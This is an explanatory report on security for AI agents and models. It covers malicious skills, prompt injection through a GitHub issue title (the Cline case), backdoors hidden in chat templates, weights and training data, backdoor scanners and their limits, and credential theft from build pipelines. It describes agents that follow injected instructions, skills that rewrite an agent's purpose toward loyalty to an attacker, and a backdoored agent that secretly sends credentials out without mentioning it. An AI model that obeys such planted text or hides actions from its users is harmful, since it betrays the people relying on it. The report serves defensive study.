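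Attackers succeeded more often when they put the harmful part in a script and used the skill's instructions to get the agent to run it. The success rate rose from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for the others, often because the model ran the script without reading it. This is a good reason to limit what an agent's commands can access, regardless of how the model interprets the instructions.

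Many defences against hostile text depend on separating instructions from data. A web page is data, for example, so the agent should ignore any orders in it. Schmotz and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for skills, because a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. A defence for skills has to check whether each instruction fits the task and the user's authority.

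### Can a scanner find malicious skills before anyone installs them?

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanning tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and generated most of the rest, checking each generated skill by running it in a sandbox before including it.

The best configuration, Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged only four harmless skills and caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

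A false-alarm rate of 23% is a serious problem when most skills are harmless. Guo and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk that found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 1.9%. If Sentry's scanner performed as it did in the benchmark, out of 10,000 such skills it would catch about 188 of the 191 malicious ones and flag nearly 2,300 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 13 would be real, and someone would have to review all the flagged skills to tell which ones were malicious.

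Most scanners had more trouble when the attack was entirely in the instructions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with only malicious instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, so they can be detected, but its false alarms suggest that it achieved this partly by flagging skills too readily.

Results on skills found in the wild can be misleading. VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9% on the 703 real samples, because 86.6% of them delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus engines recognise. Two accounts had published 81% of the samples, so the detection rate mostly measures how well VirusTotal recognises a few campaigns.

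Attackers can also adapt to the scanner. Saha and colleagues built a copy of ClawHub's review process and reworded malicious skills without changing any code. Depending on the method, between 36.5% and 100% of the reworded skills avoided a verdict that would have blocked publication. Scanning is still worth doing because it removes crude attacks, which are the majority, but passing a scan is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

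### Approving a name and approving its content

Hooks, skills and tool definitions raise the same question of consent, because people usually approve a folder, skill or MCP server by its name or location. The agent then runs whatever content is there at the time.

Approving an MCP server called "file-search" doesn't settle which program its start command will fetch next month or what instructions its tool descriptions will give the model. If an agent starts the servers listed in a project without asking, opening the project is enough to run someone else's program. Claude Code prevents this by not letting a copied project approve its own servers, but the content of a server the user has approved can still change.

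The makers of these tools can reply that users consent when they open a folder they have marked as trusted. Antunovic (2026) notes in *Miasma Worm* that the hooks and tasks are documented features working as designed. VS Code asks before it runs a project's automatic tasks for the first time. The argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a project enough to build it will run its build scripts anyway, and those could be just as harmful.

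The one-time trust prompt gives weaker protection when a project changes after the user has approved it, as nearly all projects do. A regular contributor to durabletask would have marked the folder as trusted long before June. Downloading the malicious commit changed what would run there, but the folder stayed on the trusted list. People also clone repositories just to read them, and SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* says that developers click through the prompt without reading it.

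One remedy is to tie approval to a hash of the content, so that any change cancels the approval and the user has to decide again. Tenable recommends a similar check for automated builds, which records the hashes of the agent's settings files and stops the build if one changes. The table applies this idea to the attacks described above.

| Attack | Would a hash of the approved file reveal it? |
|---|---|
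| Worm adds a hook to existing settings | Yes, if the worm can't also alter the stored hash |
| Developer pulls Miasma's commit into a trusted folder | Yes |
| Developer opens an infected project for the first time | No, because there is no earlier approval to compare |
| Author rewrites an approved skill | Yes |
| Approved hook downloads new code at each session | No, because the settings file stays the same |
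| Remote MCP server changes its behaviour | No, because no local file changes |

Binding approval to a hash would have interrupted the attacks that did most to spread the worms. But the hash has to cover every file that a hook or skill can start. If it covered only Claude Code's settings file, an attacker could leave the hook unchanged and replace the script it runs. The agent should run code downloaded from the internet at run time only if that code matches a fixed hash of its own.

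The stored hashes also need protection. Malware with the user's permissions can edit a settings file and then update a hash saved next to it, so the hashes should be kept where changing them requires higher privileges. Tenable's proposal avoids this problem by running the check in the build system, but that doesn't protect a developer who opens the project on a laptop, where these hooks ran.

The other drawback is that prompts interrupt people. Claude Code edits a project's settings itself when a user chooses "don't ask again", and popular skills change often. If every small edit brings up the same prompt, people will learn to dismiss it. It would be better to skip the prompt for harmless preferences and show the exact change whenever a file gains a hook, a new command or wider permissions. That is fairly easy for settings, which have a fixed format, but someone still has to judge whether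 a new sentence in a skill is reasonable.

### Instructions that survive in memory

An agent's long-term memory, like a hook, can survive a repair. If an agent reads a malicious document and saves a false note, as in the attack Chu describes, updating the agent program won't remove the note, and later sessions will load it.

Attackers have also tried to rewrite an agent's standing instructions directly. Guo and colleagues describe two skills from ClawHub that presented the agent as an autonomous being with its own mission. A helper script replaced the agent's stated purpose with loyalty to the attacker's project. It also added orders to collect other agents' instructions and spread the project to them. Removing such a skill wouldn't restore any prompt the script had already rewritten and saved.

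In Skill-Inject, Schmotz and colleagues compared skills that had a malicious instruction only in the body with skills that also had one in the description, which the agent loads at the start of every session. With a warning policy in force, the average attack success rate across three models was 26.1% when only the body had a malicious instruction and 43.7% when the description had one too. The experiment didn't involve memory, but many agents also load their saved notes at the start of a session, so a poisoned note may have a similar advantage.

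Hashes don't work well for memory, because the agent is supposed to keep changing it. A record of where each note came from would be more useful, because after an attack the user could delete everything the agent had saved from a particular web page, email or skill. Without such a record, it is safer to erase all memory written since the attack began, including useful notes.

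## Can tampering with the model file itself be detected?

A defender who has a trustworthy copy of a model can easily tell whether another copy differs from it. Without one, they have to look for signs of tampering in the model itself, and current methods miss some altered models and flag some clean ones.

The attacks described so far did not change the model. But many agents run on open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for anyone to download. Other people convert, repackage and republish these files, and any of them could alter the files. With a hosted model, such as the one behind Claude Code, only the host can inspect the file.

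### Changes to code, templates and weights

| What someone changed | When it takes effect | What can find it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code in the model file | When a program loads the file | Malware scanners | Tests of the model's answers |
| The chat template or settings | At each request, or when a trigger appears | Comparison with the maker's text | Malware scanners, filters on the user's messages |
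| The weights | When a trigger appears | Comparison with a trusted copy; sometimes a backdoor scanner | Malware scanners, ordinary performance tests |

Some model files can hold program code as well as numbers. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run whatever code an attacker put in it, and the model plays no part in the attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanners as a first defence.

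A chat template is a small program that runs at every request and arranges the conversation in the format the model learned in training, with marks that separate the system's instructions from the user's messages. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. If the user's latest message contained a certain phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original. The phrase cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and the researchers measured no loss without it. Altered templates also hijacked agents' tools in two benchmarks and got past every defence those benchmarks offered, because filters on incoming text don't check an instruction that the template itself adds.

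The altered files passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also got altered templates past Hugging Face's checks. A language model they used to review the templates caught only a small fraction of them.

This gap looks fairly easy to close, because a template is short, readable text. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and template together, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. Hugging Face could review that many by hand and flag any new one. Updating the software that runs the model would not replace this review, because a template backdoor uses only ordinary template features and works on fully patched software. A sandbox fixes a different problem, a 2024 flaw in one such program that let templates run code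 on the user's machine.

Altered weights are much harder to find because nobody can read them as text. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. Finding and changing them took 332 seconds. The edited model printed a short marker word when given a trigger. On eight reference prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts can't show that the two models behave alike in general, and printing a marker is much simpler than running a command. But a small edit was enough to plant a hidden response that a casual test would miss.

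### How model signing works

Signing a model makes all three kinds of change detectable if they happen after the maker signs it. The standard method is the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works much like Anthropic's signed list of hashes for Claude Code. A tool lists the hash of every file in the model, including the template, in a manifest. The maker signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. To check a download, according to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool first verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

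Suppose a toy model consists of three one-word files. After the maker signs them, someone changes the template from "hello" to "Hello". The table gives the first 16 digits of each SHA-256 hash.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights ("world") | 486ea46224d1bb4f | 486ea46224d1bb4f | Yes |
| Settings ("test") | 9f86d081884c7d65 | 9f86d081884c7d65 | Yes |
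| Template ("hello", now "Hello") | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e | 185f8db32271fe25 | No |

The signature is still valid because the manifest is unchanged, but the third hash doesn't match, so the check fails. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. They could then sign the altered manifest with their own key, which would produce a valid signature from a different signer, so the check has to include the signer's identity. This is why the user names the expected signer in the command given in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool. An attacker could also delete the signature file, which works against anyone who doesn't require one.

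At present, few people are likely to notice a missing signature. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and users have to run the check themselves with a tool that is separate from the software that loads the model. NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop the tool. In the workflow Tanveer describes, a developer downloads a model from a public site with a single line of code and uses it without any signature check.

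Fogel and colleagues point out that makers usually publish full-size weights, while community members produce the compressed versions that people run. Compression changes the bytes, so the maker's signature isn't valid for the compressed file. The person who converts the model would have to sign it, and users would have to decide whether to trust a stranger's signature.

### Backdoors that enter before the signature

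If an attacker altered the weights before the maker signed them, or added poisoned examples to the training data, the maker signs a model that contains the backdoor, and every later check succeeds. The maker may be honest and unaware of the backdoor.

Poisoned examples pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, while the rest of the data trains the model to behave normally. An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues in which the number needed was nearly constant, even for large models. Adding more clean data would then do little to dilute their effect.

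An agent can learn to misuse its tools in this way. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned (trained further) on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent credentials to an outsider. The agent learned to make the extra call only when the date was in 2026, so a company testing it in 2025 would have found nothing wrong. According to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent made the call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it in its visible reply.

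The largest of these experiments shows that planting a backdoor doesn't always work. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on data containing 1% to 10% poisoned examples, producing about 800 backdoored versions. The best backdoor for making a model label dangerous requests as safe worked 70% to 100% of the time in five of the models, but only 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Backdoors that gave answers a hostile tone worked at least 71% of the time in four models and almost never in the other two, which had 7 and 70 billion parameters. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how easily someone can poison a model.

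### How well do backdoor scanners work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model file but no clean copy and no guess about the trigger. It takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
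2. It collects the strings that recur most often and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts.
3. It scores each piece on three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less random, and the usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

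The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-reply test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

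All of these backdoors also used a fixed string as their trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model related to it. The test used a single sampling setting and very short samples, so Microsoft's full scanner might have done better, but a trigger based on a topic gives it no exact string to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internals. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

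Tanveer's scanner shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Rejecting only the "backdoored" models gives no false alarms but misses one of the five backdoored models, while rejecting the "suspicious" ones as well leaves no models to use. The scanner can help an investigator decide where to look first, but it can't approve a model for use.

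A defender who has clean models for comparison can look for unusual changes in the weights, but harmless differences in training also change the weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) initially flagged two of six clean models because they were trained in smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. However, the threshold for the Qwen family of models is based on a single clean model.

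Hughes and colleagues gave the defender more help by assuming that the defender knew what bad behaviour to look for. They added about 24,000 random tokens to prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced that behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test measures only whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it. A real defender would also have to think of it, which is harder if the trigger is a long phrase or a topic. In one poisoned model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from the others. The researchers point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspect anyway.

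Scanning is even harder without access to the model file. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models using only their inputs and outputs. The better of two methods found a trigger in about 2% of attempts and gave false positives in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. More attempts would improve the odds of detection for most of the models, but neither method found anything in one of the six.

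### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better scanners will help, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some models so well that no efficient test will find it.

Their proof concerns classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. An honest trainer produces a classifier h, while a dishonest one produces a classifier g and a secret key. For any input x, anyone with the key can find a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). For example, they could change a few digits in a rejected loan application and get it approved. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish g from h noticeably better than by guessing.

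If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the result holds for any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. Without the signing key, a tester has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. But someone who examines the weights may notice the extra component.

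The result for testers who can see all the weights is more surprising but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay untrained. One type computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which researchers believe to be hard and on which much of the newest cryptography depends. A similar proof for another type of single-layer network rests on a different hardness assumption.

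Language models have many layers, and training adjusts their weights throughout, so this second proof doesn't cover them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that later work extends the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far too slow to use in practice. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version for deep networks, but the first layer must still be random and untrained, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. They also point out that, in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the key's, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

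*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the defender's favour for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples. To respond to new triggers, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from those examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

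Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a scrambled combination of all 16 numbers, both the model and the defender did no better than guessing. In practice, examples are hard to get, and a defender who has never seen the trigger has nothing to learn from. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, as Tanveer did.

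The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that works on every possible model, but it doesn't show that the backdoors people plant in language models today are undetectable. For now, the scanners' practical weaknesses matter more than this theoretical limit.

### Repairing a model

Like a malicious hook, an altered model file survives reinstalling the agent program, which loads the file again at the next start. The best remedy is to download the model again from its maker and compare its hashes with a record from before the attack. That doesn't help if the maker's release already contained the backdoor. The remaining options are then an older version from before the poisoning, if anyone knows when it happened, or a different model.

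Retraining the altered model is less reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under the usual training method. A user would probably notice that such a model had learned nothing, so a real attacker would want a subtler method. Fine-tuning can even trigger a backdoor itself, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites.

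Deleting parts of the network has mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, a main component of a language model, backdoors that made models answer harmful requests worked about 10% of the time, down from 21%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers worked more often after the researchers deleted 90% of the network than before, although the models then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

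*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised training, called targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. But it may not work on other models, and defenders can only check the result with the same imperfect scanners.

The agent program's permission rules can still limit the damage from a bad model. Monitoring tool calls was one of the methods that caught SilentCall's hidden transfers, and a rule that blocks unknown destinations could have stopped them. Such rules are much less useful against a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because the user asked it to write code.

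## Why did attackers return after the first repair?

Patching a security flaw doesn't revoke the credentials an attacker has already stolen through it. A stolen token for publishing releases still works after the patch, because the registry checks only that the token is valid. The usual remedy is credential rotation, which means replacing any secrets that may have been stolen and revoking the old ones. In early 2026, the makers of the coding agent Cline and the security scanner Trivy each fixed a flaw and rotated their credentials. In both cases, less than three weeks later, an attacker used access that the rotation should have ended to publish a release under the project's name.

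### How an issue title could lead to Cline's release secrets

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort new "issues", the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the job let Claude run shell commands.

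The job copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a title could contain instructions. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this on his own copy of the project. He wrote a title instructing the agent to install a helper package before doing anything else. The agent complied in every attempt, and the package's install script ran as soon as the agent fetched it, before the model could read the script. Anyone who did the same to Cline's own job could have taken over its agent.

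The agent's job had modest permissions. It could read the source code and write on issues, and the only valuable secret it could reach was a key for Anthropic's models. Cline's publish tokens were in a different job, which built and released a test version every night. But the two jobs shared a build cache, which stores downloaded packages so that each build doesn't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, any job running on a project's main branch could read and write this cache, even if nobody had set the job up to use it.

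Khan explains how an attacker could get from one job to the other by poisoning the cache:

1. The attacker's code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. It can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache is over its limit.
2. It saves tampered packages under the names that the nightly job will look for. Each name included a hash of the project's public list of packages, but not of the packages themselves, so tampered contents could go under the right name.
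3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job restores the tampered packages from the cache and runs the code in them.
4. That code copies the tokens for npm and for the two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX.

GitHub had made the first step easier a month before Cline added the job. Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once a day. It then began removing them immediately, so an attacker could do everything up to the nightly build in a single run.

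The tokens for Cline's nightly test version gave the same access as those for its production version, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both versions. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the risk. But the approval protected the release job, and someone who holds the token can upload a file without running that job.

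### The npm token that still worked

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

By then, someone had probably already poisoned the cache. Khan found that the nightly job had failed in an unusual way several times between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He couldn't tell whether this person was a criminal or another researcher, or whether they had come in through the issue-sorting agent.

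On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all three publish tokens, that the old ones were no longer valid and that users didn't need to do anything. It had also audited its past releases and found that every extension release since 21 December matched a tagged version in the repository and that all 41 npm versions were consistent with the source code.

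The audit found, probably correctly, that nobody had yet used a stolen token to publish anything. It did not show whether a stolen token would still work the next day, which trying the old npm token would have shown in minutes.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. To check the rotation, its staff looked at npm's organisation-wide token page, which listed no active tokens. The exposed token was active but didn't appear there. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later and cancelled the right token.

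Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, the agent framework. The main program file was identical, so checking only that file's hash would have revealed nothing wrong. Cline describes the payload as harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and GitHub's official advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. That fairly describes the damage, but users still got a second agent they hadn't asked for. The attacker's choice of payload limited the harm more than Cline's response did, since the same token could have delivered a credential stealer.

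The two accounts of the incident agree on the main facts, and Cline told Khan that he had been right about the credentials. The accounts do not resolve whether the anonymous emailer also had a working Open VSX token, as the emailer claimed. Cline maintains that it had properly replaced that token on 9 February and found no unauthorised releases on Open VSX. Nobody has established whether the emailer published version 2.3.0.

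Cline now requires staff to verify a rotation by testing that the old credential no longer works or by matching the credential's fingerprint, rather than only checking a dashboard. It also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and moved its npm releases to trusted publishing, so it no longer stores an npm token that could be stolen.

### Trivy: new secrets within the intruder's reach

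Trivy, maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a build job that let code proposed by outsiders run with access to the project's secrets. Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, attributes the attack to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which stole an access token, made the repository private and deleted several years of releases. According to the security company ARMO, the attack also published a malicious editor extension that started AI coding assistants in permissive modes and had them look for credentials.

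The Trivy team disclosed the attack on 1 March and rotated its credentials. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says this rotation "was not atomic", meaning the team didn't cancel all the credentials at once. The rotation took a few days, during which an intruder with one valid token could have read the new secrets as the team created them.

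The attacker then returned twice. The times in the table come from the advisory and Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), and the details of the access used on 22 March come from Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Access used |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, from 17:43 | Moved 76 of 77 version tags of trivy-action and all seven of setup-trivy to malicious code; published Trivy 0.69.4 | The service account that ran Trivy's release automation |
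| 22 March, from 15:43 | Published malicious Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software images | Docker Hub credentials stolen separately |
| 22 March, about 21:40 | Made internal Aqua repositories public | A service account's token that covered two of Aqua's GitHub organisations |

The two add-ons in the first row, trivy-action and setup-trivy, let projects run or install Trivy on GitHub's build service. Most projects refer to them by version tag, so when the attacker moved the tags, pipelines ran different code even though their owners had changed nothing. The attacker copied the author, date and message of each original commit and altered a single file. In trivy-action, a credential stealer ran first and the genuine scan followed, so the user saw the expected results.

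The repair on 19 March took longer than it seemed at the time. According to Aqua Security's timeline, the team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but according to the advisory, trivy-action remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. Sharma, writing between those times, warned that most of trivy-action's tags still led to the stealer.

An intruder who still has access can also obstruct the response. Someone deleted the public discussion where users were warning each other about version 0.69.4. When another user opened a new thread to ask why, at least 17 accounts posted meaningless praise in it within one second. One participant thought the attacker had probably deleted the discussion to slow people down. The spam is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

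There are three explanations of how the attacker kept access after 1 March. In *20 Days Later* (2026), an early analysis, BoostSecurity Labs considered it highly likely that the attacker reused the token stolen in February, and questioned whether anyone had ever replaced it. The advisory suggests that the attacker read the new secrets during the slow rotation. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), which draws on a later chronology from Aqua, reports that the team cancelled the credentials it knew were compromised, but activity continued through another user's token. That token appeared again on 19 March.

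CloudSEK's account deserves the most weight because it follows a particular token through logged activity, whereas the advisory describes only what the attacker could have done. The accounts could both be true, since the surviving token may have given access to the new secrets, but they point to different mistakes. If the team didn't know about the second user's token, working faster wouldn't have helped, because the token would have stayed off the list. If the list was complete, the problem was the gap of a few days.

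The events of 22 March suggest that the list was incomplete. CloudSEK notes that investigators hadn't previously considered the service account compromised, and the Docker Hub credentials let the attacker publish without using GitHub, where the project had made its earlier repairs. The project did not invalidate all previously issued credentials until after these events, when it carried out what itaysk (2026), in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, calls a full credential reset.

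### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua could cancel its own credentials, but not those that the tampered scanner had collected from other people's pipelines. Each project that had run the scanner had to rotate its own. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, released a worm less than 24 hours after the tags moved. The worm used stolen tokens to publish malicious npm packages, and it infected 28 packages belonging to one organisation in under a minute.

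LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many different models, used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why a security scan could reach the project's release credentials. All the steps in the build pipeline shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials for PyPI and two other services, and the pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the theft, since a pinned scanner would have been the clean version and an isolated scanner would have had no publishing token to steal.

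On 24 March, just under five days after the Trivy tags moved, an attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both contained a credential stealer. In 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the stealer whenever Python started. Attackers later used the same kind of file against agent-framework.

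The startup file had a bug. It launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. A researcher at the company FutureSearch noticed the problem while testing an MCP plug-in for the code editor Cursor. The plug-in had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, so he was exposed without having chosen to use LiteLLM. Trend Micro thinks the stealer might have run unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug.

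LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) estimates that PyPI quarantined the files after about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro gives about three hours. LiteLLM still asks anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and this longer period is safer to use.

The evidence linking the LiteLLM attack to Trivy is strong but incomplete. The stealers in both attacks packed stolen data into an archive with the same unusual name and used the same type of encryption. LiteLLM's explanation is that the tampered scanner read its publishing credentials during a scan. However, CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the record of the build that ran the scanner, the identity of the token used for the upload, or PyPI's login records. In its first notice, LiteLLM also said someone might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. The same group was almost certainly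 responsible for both attacks, and the scanner is the most likely route between them.

LiteLLM's response went further than Trivy's first one. The team deleted or replaced the affected keys and nearby ones, without requiring evidence that each had been stolen. It changed the maintainers' accounts, stopped all releases and compared 20 earlier PyPI versions with their source code. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that ran different tasks in separate environments.

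The campaign continued against other software. Microsoft (2026) recorded an attack on 23 March on KICS, a security scanner made by Checkmarx. It also recorded attacks in late April on KICS's Docker Hub repository and the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. KICS was therefore hit through a second distribution channel about a month after the first, much as Trivy had been.

### When the safety tool carries the attack

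Trivy and KICS are both security scanners. Trend Micro explains that such tools attract attackers because a scanner needs broad access to files, settings and memory, and whoever controls the scanner gets the same access. Projects also tend to run scanners automatically on every build.

Tools that check a model's behaviour carry a similar risk. Guardrails AI is a Python framework that developers add to applications to validate a language model's output and enforce safety rules, so it is often part of an agent's safety protocol. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of its package, guardrails-ai 0.10.1, on PyPI. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* found that the only change was about 15 lines added to one file. When a program on Linux loaded the package, those lines downloaded a second program from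 the internet and ran it.

According to Gurucul, the maintainers said that an attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start build jobs in several of the company's repositories. The jobs exposed the publishing secrets, which the attacker used to upload the package. OpenSSF's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the attack to the Mini Shai-Hulud worm and TeamPCP.

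The damage could have spread well beyond the safety checks. A library runs inside the program that loads it and can normally read everything that program can, including keys for models and cloud services. A malicious version could also approve outputs that it should block, although the published analyses describe only the downloader. Developers could leave a tampered checker with little to steal by running it as a separate process that receives text, returns a verdict and holds no keys of its own, though this is somewhat slower and takes extra work.

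In the Guardrails AI case, one employee's token led in several steps to the secrets used for publishing, and a separate process wouldn't fix that underlying problem. The attacks on Cline and Trivy followed the same pattern. The first credential an intruder gets often matters more for what it lets them read than for what it lets them do directly.

### Which order of replacement locks the intruder out?

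Suppose a project keeps three secrets in one store: an automation token, a publish token and a cloud key. Anyone with the automation token can read everything in the store, but the other two secrets give no access to it. An intruder has copies of all three and checks the store often. The team replaces the secrets one at a time, in one of six possible orders, and each time cancels the old value before saving the new one.

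| Order of replacement | New secrets the intruder has at the end |
|---|---|
| Automation token, publish token, cloud key | None |
| Automation token, cloud key, publish token | None |
| Publish token, automation token, cloud key | Publish token |
| Cloud key, automation token, publish token | Cloud key |
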